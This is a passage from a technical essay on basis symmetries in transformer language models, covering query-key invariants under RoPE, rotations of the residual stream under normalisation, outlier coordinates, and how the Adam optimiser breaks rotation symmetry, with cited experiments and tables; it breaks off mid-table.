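The new invariant is easy to see if we write the two coordinates in a plane as one complex number. The example then has q = 1 + 2i and k = 3 + i. A permitted change multiplies q by some complex number z and divides k by the conjugate of z, so the product of q with the conjugate of k stays the same. Here that product is 5 + 5i. Its real part is the ordinary dot product, and its imaginary part determines how the score differs between a token some distance before and one the same distance after. The forbidden matrix A keeps the real part at 5 but changes the imaginary part from 5 to 12.

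Each plane therefore has an identity, given by its frequency, but the two axes within it do not. There is also evidence that models use the planes differently. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) finds that heads that retrieve content rely on the slow planes, while the fast planes represent position. This makes sense because a slow plane barely turns between nearby tokens, so it hardly affects a comparison of content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia (2025) could control a transformer's performance on tasks that depend only on position or only on content by changing which frequencies its heads could use.

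Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested the imaginary part's role in induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. Induction uses two kinds of head. A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current one. Li removed the imaginary part from one head at a time in three RoPE models. In each model, the removal that hurt induction most was from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410m, this removal raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24, while removal from nearly any other head made almost no difference. Small models that Li trained with a penalty against the imaginary part still learned induction, but about 1.4 times more slowly.

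### Heads with normalised queries and keys

The proofs above do not cover models that normalise each query and key before the dot product. Many current models do this, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, according to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026). The normalisation formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) is the same RMSNorm that models apply to the residual stream, with gains that all heads in a layer usually share.

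Dividing by size rules out most stretching, and the gains single out axes much as they do in the residual stream. One can merge the residual-stream gains into the next weight matrix, but only the RoPE rotation and the dot product follow the gains here. If the two gains in a plane differ in size, the only remaining change of axes within that plane is to reverse both. A query coordinate in such a model therefore has a definite axis, whether or not anything interpretable lines up with it.

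Tao and colleagues also treat the length of a key in ordinary attention as a measure of how strongly its token attracts queries. When they shuffled key lengths between texts in a small model without normalisation, the loss rose by 0.188, so the shuffle disrupted something the model relies on. The size of the rise is less informative, because an equivalent copy of the model with stretched keys would have different ratios between key lengths, and the same shuffle would change its loss by a different amount.

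### Reading a head from its weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, avoids this problem by using only the query-key matrix. With RoPE, that matrix depends on the distance Δ between two tokens:

M(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K

For each distance Δ, Bento divides the squared size of M(Δ) − M(0) by the squared size of M(0). It averages this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts, to get a single number ρ for each head. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on any of the sampled distances, whatever the input. A large ρ means the head can respond to position, though it may not do so on a given text.

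Induction heads match content at any distance, so they should have a low ρ. Bento scored every head in four models by how strongly it performs induction on repeated random sequences, and compared this ranking with the ranking by ρ. A rank correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites.

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
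|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

These correlations are strong for a number computed without running the model on any text. A low ρ is not enough to identify an induction head, because many heads with a low ρ do something else.

A second experiment is less convincing. YaRN changes the RoPE frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts. Bento applied it to Mistral-7B, either in all heads or only in the half with the highest ρ. On short texts, perplexity rose from 7.63 to 19.37 with all heads changed and to 12.92 with half changed. Changing fewer heads might do less damage regardless of which heads they are, and Bento reports no comparison with a random half.

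The invariance of ρ also has limits. Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the attention weights, but it can change ρ. The size of M also depends on how one measures lengths in the residual stream, so multiplying a normalisation layer's gains into W_Q and W_K before computing ρ would give a different value.

### Labels on heads, planes and coordinates

"Previous-token head" is a sound label because changing the axes inside a head does not affect which tokens it attends to. The head's index in the layer is arbitrary, since the heads can be reordered. The evidence for such a label must also be invariant. Researchers often judge which heads matter by how steeply the loss changes with their weights. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves that rescaling queries against keys can put the heads in any order by this measure without changing the model's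 predictions. In the most extreme of 14 tests, on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each of two equivalent copies. The two lists differed in four heads. One copy then classified 94.84% of reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Kim's *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that equivalent copies can also diverge in further training, because the optimiser Adam does not adjust its steps to the rescaling.

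A frequency plane can also have a label, such as "carries this head's preference for the previous token", and so can the whole query-key matrix. But "query coordinate 7 detects French" cannot be a fact about an ordinary head. Without RoPE, any invertible matrix can mix coordinate 7 with the other coordinates, and with RoPE, a rotation can still mix it with the other coordinate in its frequency plane.

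The claim behind such a label may still be true in another form. Let f be the direction in the residual stream that indicates French text, and g a direction that indicates a French article such as "le". The number fᵀMg is the amount this pair of directions adds to the attention score from French text to an earlier article. If it is large and positive, the head tends to attend from French text to French articles, whatever axes we use for its queries and keys.

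## Coordinates of the residual stream in the trained network

The directions f and g are vectors in the residual stream, so their coordinates depend on the stream's axes. Changing these axes takes more work than changing those inside one head, because every block reads from the stream and adds to it.

### Rotating the whole stream

The weight matrices that write to the stream are the token embeddings (which supply its starting vectors), the output matrix W_O of each head, and the last matrix of each MLP. Those that read from it are W_Q, W_K and W_V in each head, the first matrix or matrices of each MLP, and the unembedding, which turns the final state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

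Let R be any rotation. We replace every writing matrix W with RW and every reading matrix W with WRᵀ, so that the stream holds Rh wherever it used to hold h. Before a block reads the stream, the model normalises it. Leaving out the gains for now, and a constant factor, this means N(h) = h/|h|. A rotation preserves lengths, so N(Rh) = RN(h), and the block receives

WRᵀN(Rh) = WRᵀRN(h) = WN(h)

Because the block receives the same input as before, it computes the same output, and its new writing matrix rotates that output by R before adding it to the stream. The same holds for every later block, and the unembedding reverses the rotation, so the logits do not change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves this for every transformer that uses RMSNorm without gains.

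The 53-degree rotation from the two-dimensional example illustrates this. Suppose the state is (5, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). A block with reading vector (2, 0) takes the dot product of that vector with the normalised state, which is 2, and adds twice its writing vector (0, 1) to the stream, giving (5, 2). In the rotated copy, the state is (3, 4), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The reading vector is (1.2, 1.6), so the dot product is again 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The writing vector is (−0.8, 0.6), so the new state is (1.4, 5.2), which is (5, 2) rotated.

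### Why other invertible maps fail

Because the model normalises the residual stream, not every invertible matrix can transform the stream without changing the model's output, even if all the other matrices change to match. A common, stronger version of the claim, which Elhage and colleagues made in 2023, allows any invertible matrix. This would be true if the model consisted only of matrices that read from and write to the stream.

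Suppose an invertible matrix D transforms the stream and every reading matrix includes D⁻¹ to compensate. The block then receives D⁻¹N(Dh) = h/|Dh| instead of h/|h|. The direction is right, but the length is off by a factor of |h|/|Dh|. If D doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, this factor is 1/2 for the state (5, 0) and 1 for the state (0, 5). The weights are the same for every token, so they cannot correct both. The factor is the same for all states only if D is a rotation multiplied by a constant. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accordingly describes the freedom as one shared rotation and one positive scale, and the normalisation divides out the scale.

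The larger freedom, to make any invertible change of basis, does exist after the last normalisation, where only the unembedding reads the vector. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, when the vectors span the space, two sets of final vectors and unembeddings give the same next-token probabilities only if an invertible matrix connects them, apart from a constant vector that can be added to every token's unembedding. Cain made such a change at the corresponding point of an image classifier, between its last hidden layer and its linear output, so the result holds there but doesn't carry over to the middle of a transformer's stream.

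Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which narrows the choice of basis even where any invertible matrix would leave the outputs unchanged. Bento and Seabra prove that a continuous family of matrices that never changes this penalty can contain only rotations. Two copies of a head that differ by a stretch give the same outputs but have different penalties.

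### What the gains do to the symmetry

In real models the gains come between the normalisation and the reading matrix. If the gains are 2 and 1, the copy rotated by 53 degrees would need to replace them with the matrix whose rows are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64). A list of two gains has no place for the off-diagonal entries of 0.48. *Astro* (2026) describes the same obstacle as an engineering problem, in which the rotation turns a quick scaling of each coordinate into a full matrix multiplication. At a width of 4,096, almost 17 million numbers would replace 4,096 gains.

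Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves that only signed permutations remain. The proof uses the requirement that the rotated gains form a diagonal matrix at every normalisation layer. A rotation can mix two coordinates and still meet this requirement only if their gains are equal at every layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models. Up to 345 coordinates in a single layer shared a gain with another coordinate, but no pair had equal gains in all layers.

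LayerNorm allows fewer changes of basis because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates. The state (3, 1) has an average of 2, so it becomes (1, −1), and dividing by size leaves this unchanged. If we reverse the second axis first, the state is (3, −1) and its average is 1. Subtracting the average gives (2, −2), and dividing by size gives (1, −1) again. Reversing the second axis back then gives (1, 1) instead of the correct (1, −1). Reversing both axes works because the average changes sign too. With gains in place, a LayerNorm model therefore allows permutations and a sign flip of the whole stream.

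When Sweeney applied allowed relabellings to seven models, no logit changed by more than 0.00013. But flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed logits by as much as 106.

Other researchers remove the gains before they rotate. Multiplying by the gains and then by a reading matrix W is the same as multiplying by the single matrix W·diag(γ), where diag(γ) has the gains on its diagonal. After this merge, every gain equals 1 and all rotations are available. Ashkboos and colleagues similarly reduce LayerNorm to RMSNorm by subtracting the average from everything that the writing matrices add to the stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same method and obtains the full group of rotations.

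| Normalisation | Gains left in place | Gains merged into reading matrices |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Signed permutations | All rotations |
| LayerNorm | Permutations and one global sign | All rotations, once RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm |
| RMSNorm on a block's output | Signed permutations | Merging is impossible |

The last row concerns models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotating the stream changes the function of such a model unless its gains are all equal. The gains come after the block's last matrix and before the addition, so they have no adjacent matrix to absorb them.

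### Which group applies to "coordinate 17"

For ordinary RMSNorm models, the two results address different questions. A model whose gains all equal 1 is a valid setting of the same architecture, so merging the gains is another change of weights that preserves the input-output function. If any such change counts as a gauge transformation, then all rotations do. Sweeney says that the theorem concerns the model in its stored form and does not list every change that preserves the outputs.

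The gains are also partly arbitrary, because we can double one coordinate's gain and halve the matching column of each reading matrix without changing the model's outputs. We therefore can't determine from the outputs how the scaling is divided between gains and matrices. By contrast, an experiment could detect whether red quarks were heavier than quarks of other colours.

The label "coordinate 17 is high on French text" depends partly on the choice of basis. If signed permutations are the only allowed changes of basis, both the number 17 and the word "high" are arbitrary, because coordinate 203 may be low on French text in an equivalent copy of the network. Every copy still has an axis for French, and we can apply the description to that axis. In a LayerNorm model, the signs of all coordinates must flip together, so if coordinates 17 and 40 both rise on French text, the matching coordinates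 in any copy also move in the same direction as each other.

If all rotations count as producing equivalent copies of the network, most copies have no coordinate that does what coordinate 17 did. A claim about coordinate 17 is then about a direction in one copy of the weights, and nothing in the trained function makes that direction more suitable for a label than a random one. An experimenter can still set coordinate 17 to zero and observe an effect on the output, as with any other direction.

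The narrower group still matters for tools that store information by coordinate. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only rotations that turn every edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates. After a general rotation, setting ten coordinates to zero becomes removing a ten-dimensional subspace that involves every coordinate.

### Rotating and relabelling trained models

In an early check of the symmetry, Elhage and colleagues (2023) trained transformers in which normalisation skips the subtraction of the average and uses a single gain for the whole vector. These changes did not reduce performance. They then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of the trained model. On average, the loss rose by a tiny fraction of its total of about 3.02 nats (the unit of loss here), and by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. In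 exact arithmetic the loss would not rise at all, but computers round their numbers, so the experiment tested whether rounding gives the original axes an advantage, as some researchers had suspected. The small rise shows that it gives them hardly any, at least in the finished model.

Sweeney used the symmetry to audit published claims about coordinates. Each audit relabelled a model's coordinates with a random signed permutation, confirmed that the model behaved the same, reran the analysis and compared the coordinates it identified with the original ones. One audit, on four language models, tested gradient-times-activation attribution, which multiplies each coordinate's value by the slope of the loss with respect to that coordinate and ranks the coordinates by the result. The relabelled models gave the same logits to within about 0.00002, but their lists of the ten most important coordinates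 shared none with the original lists. After Sweeney mapped the indices back, all ten agreed. Flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change its score, because the sign of the slope flips too.

These results are unsurprising, because two random sets of ten coordinates out of 2,048 share 0.05 members on average, and the agreement after mapping back follows from the algebra. The audit shows that a list of indices alone does not identify the same coordinates in a different but equivalent copy of the model, but it does not show that the ten coordinates were a good choice of objects to rank. A rotation is a stricter test of that choice, because it spreads one coordinate's contribution over several, so no reordering recovers the original ranking.

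Getting the signs wrong can greatly reduce accuracy. Sweeney trained an adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights, that made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy. When the adapter was moved to a relabelled copy of the model using the right order and signs, accuracy was 94.4%. With the right order but no sign flips, it fell to 52.3%, about the same as with no adapter.

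### Pruning and rounding in rotated axes

Engineers use this symmetry to make models smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its axes follow the principal components of the states, the directions along which they vary most. The rotation alone leaves the predictions unchanged. The method then deletes the axes with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. When Ashkboos and colleagues cut 25% from Llama 2 70B this way, the model kept 96% of its accuracy on five reasoning tasks, and 99% after some further training. Its perplexity rose from 3.32 to 4.60.

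The planned comparison was with deleting the smallest rows or columns in the original axes, but perplexity climbed into the thousands after only a few deletions. The network's information lies mostly in a smaller number of dimensions, which don't coincide with the stored coordinates.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite kind of rotation, which spreads large values across all coordinates, again to limit the rounding error caused by a few extreme coordinates. In a simple four-bit format, the largest value determines the spacing of the levels. If it is 64, the levels are about 9 apart, and a coordinate of size 1 rounds to zero. QuaRot merges the gains and then applies a randomised Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size. At a width of 4,096, each entry is 1/64 or −1/64, so a spike of 64 in one coordinate adds only 1 or −1 to each coordinate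 after the rotation. With nearly everything rounded to four bits, the perplexity of Llama 2 70B rose by at most 0.47.

Bento and Seabra apply the GaugeQuant method to attention values and the MLP, but not to the residual stream. The method improved perplexity on Llama 2 7B but not accuracy on reasoning tasks, and they list the lack of stream rotations as one of several possible reasons.

Methods of this kind would fail if the stored axes of the stream had a role in the computation that a rotation disturbs.

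### One rotation for all layers

Each layer would benefit from its own rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues found that the principal components of different blocks do not line up, and *PrismQuant* (2026) fits a single rotation to data pooled from all layers while noting that the best rotation differs between layers. According to *ConQuR* (2026), the same rotation has to apply throughout the network because of the skip connection, which carries the stream past each block unchanged so that the block's output can be added to it.

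Suppose the stream uses axes R₁ before a block and R₂ after it. The block's writing matrix can deliver its output in the new axes, but the skip connection carries the old state in the old ones. To add the two, the model has to multiply the old state by R₂R₁ᵀ. If the rotations are equal, this matrix is the identity and can be omitted. Otherwise the model needs an extra matrix on the skip path. SliceGPT includes one for every block, and notes that no weight matrix can absorb it in advance, so the model has to perform the multiplication for each token. SliceGPT accepts this extra computation because deletion shrinks the matrix along with all the others.

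In *ReSpinQuant*, Kim, Wee and colleagues (2026) trained separate rotations for the layers of Llama 3 8B, all starting from the same Hadamard matrix. The rotations changed so little during training that R₂R₁ᵀ stayed close to the identity. A correction in a few dimensions could therefore replace the full matrix, with less computation.

R₂R₁ᵀ relates coordinates between layers as the link matrices in a QCD simulation relate them between grid points, so it acts as what physicists call a connection. In an ordinary transformer, every skip connection is a fixed identity matrix, so the symmetry is global, with one rotation for all layers and token positions. For Llama 3 8B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, that rotation still has about 8.4 million independent parameters.

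The skip connections only partly resemble a gluon field, because they form a single chain from the first layer to the last, with no closed loop around which a vector could come back rotated. We can always realign the bases layer by layer until every R₂R₁ᵀ is the identity again, so these matrices only record how our choice of basis differs between layers.

### Lengths, angles and products

The table compares three kinds of change. The last is possible only where nothing normalises the vector, such as just before the unembedding.

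| Quantity | Signed permutation | Any rotation | Any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Same | Same | Same |
| Product of a reading vector with the state | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine similarity of two states | Same | Same | Changes |
| The ten largest coordinates | Same axes, new indices | Lost | Lost |
| The value of coordinate 17 | Moves, and may change sign | Changes | Changes |

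A pair of directions f and g adds fᵀMg to an attention score, and a rotation R of the residual stream does not change this amount. The rotation changes f to Rf, g to Rg and M to RMRᵀ, and these changes cancel because RᵀR = I.

Networks with residual streams of different widths can compute the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* points out that R may be a rectangular matrix that places the stream inside a larger space, which gives the model more coordinates but leaves its outputs unchanged. In QCD, by contrast, experiments can measure the number of colours. The corresponding number for a network is the number of dimensions its states occupy, which no rotation changes.

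Cosine similarity depends on how one measures lengths. Cain repeated the digits experiment on a small network that classifies photographs. An invertible change before the final layer left every prediction the same and shifted the cosines by 0.05 on average, less than half as much as with digits. The lists of ten nearest neighbours still changed about as much as before, because small shifts are enough to reorder neighbours with close similarities. Only about 72% of the images on either the old or the new list were on both.

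This objection has much less force inside the stream, because normalisation depends on the state's length, which the permitted rotations preserve. However, LayerNorm ignores whatever part of the state is the same in all coordinates, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes, and this part can change the cosine between states. For example, the states (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. If we add 2 to every coordinate of every token embedding, they become (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1), with a cosine of 0.79, but the model's outputs don't change. Anyone who compares raw states of GPT-2 should therefore first subtract the average of each state's coordinates. The comparison also depends on whether one takes the states before or after the gains, since the values after the gains depend on how the weights are split between the gains and the matrices that follow.

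Researchers often compare probes with steering vectors in the stream. A probe is a vector whose dot product with the state indicates a property such as "this text is French", while a steering vector is added to the state to change the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the two transform differently. If a change of basis multiplies the state by a matrix A, it also multiplies the steering vector by A, but the probe must be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ to give the same reading, as with the keys and queries in a head. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is a sound measurement in the stream, though not in a space where any invertible matrix is allowed.

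### The vocabulary as a reference

The Coulomb gauge gave a quark a colour relative to a chosen reference. The vocabulary is a better reference for the residual stream because it comes from outside the network, and everyone who uses the model agrees on which output is the word "le". The unembedding has a vector for each token. When the basis of the stream is rotated, these vectors rotate with it, so their dot products with the state stay the same. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, describes them as a privileged set of directions in an otherwise arbitrary space.

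In models with separate input and output embeddings, adding the same vector to the unembedding of every token shifts all logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The vector for "le" alone is therefore not quite fixed, but the difference between the vectors for "le" and "the" is. The label "the direction that favours 'le' over 'the'" remains valid under every change of axes.

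How far into the network this reference applies is a separate question. Oskin trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and measured the angle between each attention block's output and the model's final prediction, after translating both into scores for the vocabulary. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. On average, the final prediction only became the top-scoring token at about layer 9. An angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a large space are usually almost perpendicular.

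In a second experiment, Oskin turned the value vectors in the attention heads of trained models by 10 degrees, either towards the vocabulary directions or in a random direction, without adjusting the other weights. Turning them towards the vocabulary directions increased the loss 64 times as much as turning them in a random direction. When attention didn't mix values between tokens, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin concludes that models keep their intermediate work away from the vocabulary directions so that averaging over tokens doesn't blur the prediction. Whatever the explanation, the result depends on the angle between the values and the vocabulary directions, which doesn't change when the whole model is rotated.

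Many directions are perpendicular to the vocabulary, and which of them the model uses seems to matter little. Oskin drew sets of axes at random before training and added a penalty that pushed the states in the earlier layers to vary independently along them. The models used the prescribed axes and performed as well as before.

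## How the optimiser singles out residual coordinates

Tim Dettmers reported that in trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Researchers call them outlier coordinates or outlier dimensions. They are unexpected because a transformer works equally well however we rotate its residual stream, so we would expect the stored coordinates to look like those of a randomly chosen basis.

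In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked what these outliers represent and why they line up with the axes. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 20 that points in a random direction changes each coordinate by only about 20/√1,280 ≈ 0.56.

Their own model had 200 million parameters and a stream of that width. They ran it on about 131,000 tokens and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 outliers.

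### Measuring heavy tails

The cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis, which needs no cut-off. For the coordinates x of one token's state, with mean μ, the kurtosis is

average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract the 3 and report "excess kurtosis". Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so a single extreme coordinate can dominate the result. Suppose 1,279 of 1,280 coordinates come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one equals 20. The average square is about 1.312 and the average fourth power about 128, so the kurtosis is about 74.

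The Gaussian is the right comparison because random feature directions would produce Gaussian coordinates. To pick a random direction, we can draw each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescale the result. If every feature has a random direction, each one contributes Gaussian coordinates, and their sum is also Gaussian. The kurtosis should then be close to 3 however large some of the features are.

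Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same states, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails must therefore come from how the states line up with the stored axes.

A high kurtosis shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are ordinary, because features aligned with the axes could have Gaussian values. The kurtosis test also misses a very large feature that isn't aligned with any axis.

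### Normalisation, rounding and the optimiser

Layer normalisation's unequal treatment of the axes doesn't seem to cause the heavy tails. They remained, and if anything became slightly heavier, when Elhage and colleagues trained with a single gain for all axes and without subtracting the average.

The next possible cause was rounding. Computers store large numbers less precisely, so a small feature loses accuracy when it shares a coordinate with a large one, and keeping them in separate coordinates might help. Rotating the finished model had shown that rounding hardly matters when the model runs, but it could still affect the gradients during training. The researchers therefore trained two new models that apply fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from the stream or writes to it. The first model uses one rotation for all blocks, while the second uses a different rotation for each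 read and write.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes the blocks use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3 |

Both rotated models trained as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to learn. The shared rotation moved the outliers from the residual stream's axes to those of the blocks' weights. Independent rotations almost removed the outliers, which suggests that many layers have to reinforce the same axis before it becomes extreme. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimiser, Adam, though they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

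A more direct test is to train the same model with another optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the difference isn't due to the SGD model having learned less. *S2D* (2026) cites this comparison as evidence that the extreme values come from the optimiser.

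*From Attention to Activation* (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, and about 3 with SGD. Like Adam, RMSProp scales each weight's step separately, which suggests that this scaling is the cause.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. At each step it changes the weight by

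−η m/(√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division gives weights with steep and shallow gradients steps of similar size.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (5, 0). On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient and √v is the absolute value of each component. Adam's step is then (1, 0), leaving out the factor −η. In a copy rotated by 53 degrees, the gradient is (3, 4) and the step is (1, 1). Rotated back into the original axes, that step is (1.4, −0.2), so the copy has moved along axis 2 and the original hasn't. SGD would take steps proportional to (5, 0) and (3, 4), which are the same step in different axes.

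The optimiser depends on the choice of basis because it squares each coordinate separately. For example, consider a rotation that turns (5, 0) into (3, 4). Squaring (5, 0) first gives (25, 0), which the rotation turns into (15, 20), but rotating first and then squaring gives (9, 16).

Signed permutations don't cause this problem. If we swap the two weights, their squares swap too, and if we reverse a sign, the square stays the same. Adam therefore treats the stored set of axes differently from a rotated set, but it doesn't favour coordinate 17 over coordinate 203 or positive values over negative ones.

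This does not explain why a few coordinates become huge. In the example, Adam's step in the rotated copy is spread evenly over both axes, which doesn't look like the start of an outlier. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) gets closer to an answer by tracking how successive updates change the fourth power of the activations. In a 130-million-parameter model trained on computer code, most of the growth came from a term that is quadratic in the updates. Lower learning rates and a larger ε both reduced this term. The effect of ε fits the account above, because when ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients). The term also shrank under the optimiser SOAP, which applies Adam's scaling in axes computed from the gradients instead of the stored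 axes.

### Which update rules are equivariant

An update rule is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights rotates the result in the same way. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which rules have this property when a model stores a matrix as a product, W = UVᵀ, much as an attention head stores its query-key matrix. Replacing U and V with UQ and VQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves W unchanged and turns the gradient G of each factor into GQ. A rule Φ that turns gradients into updates is equivariant if Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every Q.

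Singh proves that a rule that uses only the current gradient is equivariant exactly when it has the form

Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G, which a rotation doesn't change. H can be any matrix-valued function of GGᵀ. An equivariant rule can therefore rescale and mix whole rows, but it cannot rescale individual entries within a row. SGD is equivariant, with H constant, but a rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately is not.

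An optimiser that takes the steepest downhill step of a given size is equivariant under any rotation that preserves its measure of size. Adam roughly corresponds to measuring a step by its largest entry, which changes from 5 to 4 when (5, 0) is rotated to (3, 4). Muon, a newer optimiser, corresponds to measuring a matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, which rotations preserve. It splits its running average of the gradient into perpendicular components of different strengths and sets all the strengths to 1.

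A rotation of the residual stream acts on one side of the matrices that write to it and on the other side of those that read from it. Singh shows that SGD and Muon are equivariant to rotations on both sides.

Singh then compared how well nine optimisers recovered a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 (one built from only three independent patterns) from 462 measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and all nine optimisers found one that did. The error is the size of the difference between the recovered matrix and the true one, divided by the size of the true matrix.

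| Optimiser | Equivariant | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 |
| Adam with one shared scale | Yes | 0.20 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 |
| Signum | No | 0.45 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 |

The two groups don't overlap, but the error is only an indirect sign of equivariance. On larger matrices, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of the five sizes. Signum recovered those larger matrices almost perfectly when trained for twice as many steps. Singh also tried a version of Adam that shares one scale within each row. This version is equivariant but still gives different rows different step sizes, and its error was 0.46. Broken symmetry therefore accounts for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the version with a single shared scale, and the unequal step sizes account for the rest.

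In a second experiment, Singh tested the symmetry by starting Adam from copies of the same weights that differed by a signed permutation or a general rotation. Both changes moved the starting weights by nearly the same distance. After training, the signed permutation had changed the final matrix only by rounding error, while the general rotation had changed it by 33%.

The same thing happens in attention heads. Singh trained a small transformer on addition modulo 47, along with a copy in which he rotated each head's queries and keys. The two models initially computed the same function, and they saw the same data in the same order. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as those of two models that started a ten-millionth apart. By the end of training, their query-key matrices differed by 56%. Those matrices don't depend on the axes inside a head, so the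 two models had learned different attention patterns, though their accuracy on new sums was almost the same. With SGD, and with the version of Adam that has one shared scale, the two models did not diverge.

### Explicit and spontaneous symmetry breaking

Every training run ends with its features pointing in definite directions, even with an equivariant optimiser. It matters whether anything favoured those directions in advance. Physicists call symmetry breaking explicit when the laws favour a direction, and spontaneous when the laws favour none but the outcome still has one.

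Iron illustrates the difference between spontaneous and explicit symmetry breaking. If iron atoms had no preferred axes, a piece of iron would magnetise in a new direction each time it was cooled, which would be spontaneous breaking. An external magnetic field would break the symmetry explicitly by favouring the same direction every time. A real iron crystal combines the two even without a field. Its cubic lattice favours the six directions along the cube's edges, and chance decides which one the magnetisation takes.

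SGD treats all axes alike if the architecture and the random initialisation do. Each network represents French text along some direction, but over many random initialisations every direction is equally likely. The stored axes therefore have no advantage, which is consistent with the kurtosis of about 3.

Like the crystal, Adam explicitly favours some axes over others, namely the stored axes over rotated ones. It keeps its symmetry under signed permutations of the stored axes, which is the symmetry of a cube extended to thousands of dimensions. The random start then determines which of those axes become outliers and with which signs. Colour symmetry in QCD breaks in neither way, because the laws are the same for every colour and hadrons are colour singlets.

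A random start can also break the symmetry explicitly. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that drawing each weight uniformly from an interval isn't quite rotation-invariant, because the possible weight vectors fill a cube, whose corners lie further from the centre than its faces. Independent Gaussian draws avoid this. Singh used Gaussian starts, and the rotation changed Adam's answer on every problem but made no systematic difference to the error.

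### Pretraining without outliers

If the optimiser and the gains produce the outliers, changing both should prevent them. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Park, Lee and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weights and gave each normalisation layer a single gain for the whole vector. They kept Adam for the token embeddings because Muon is slow on such large matrices. However, they added a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, and another before the unembedding.

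They compared six versions, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The last column is the average score on ten benchmarks.

| Most weights | Embeddings | Gains | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,819 | 41.5 |
| Muon | Adam | One per coordinate | No | 1,575 | 41.5 |
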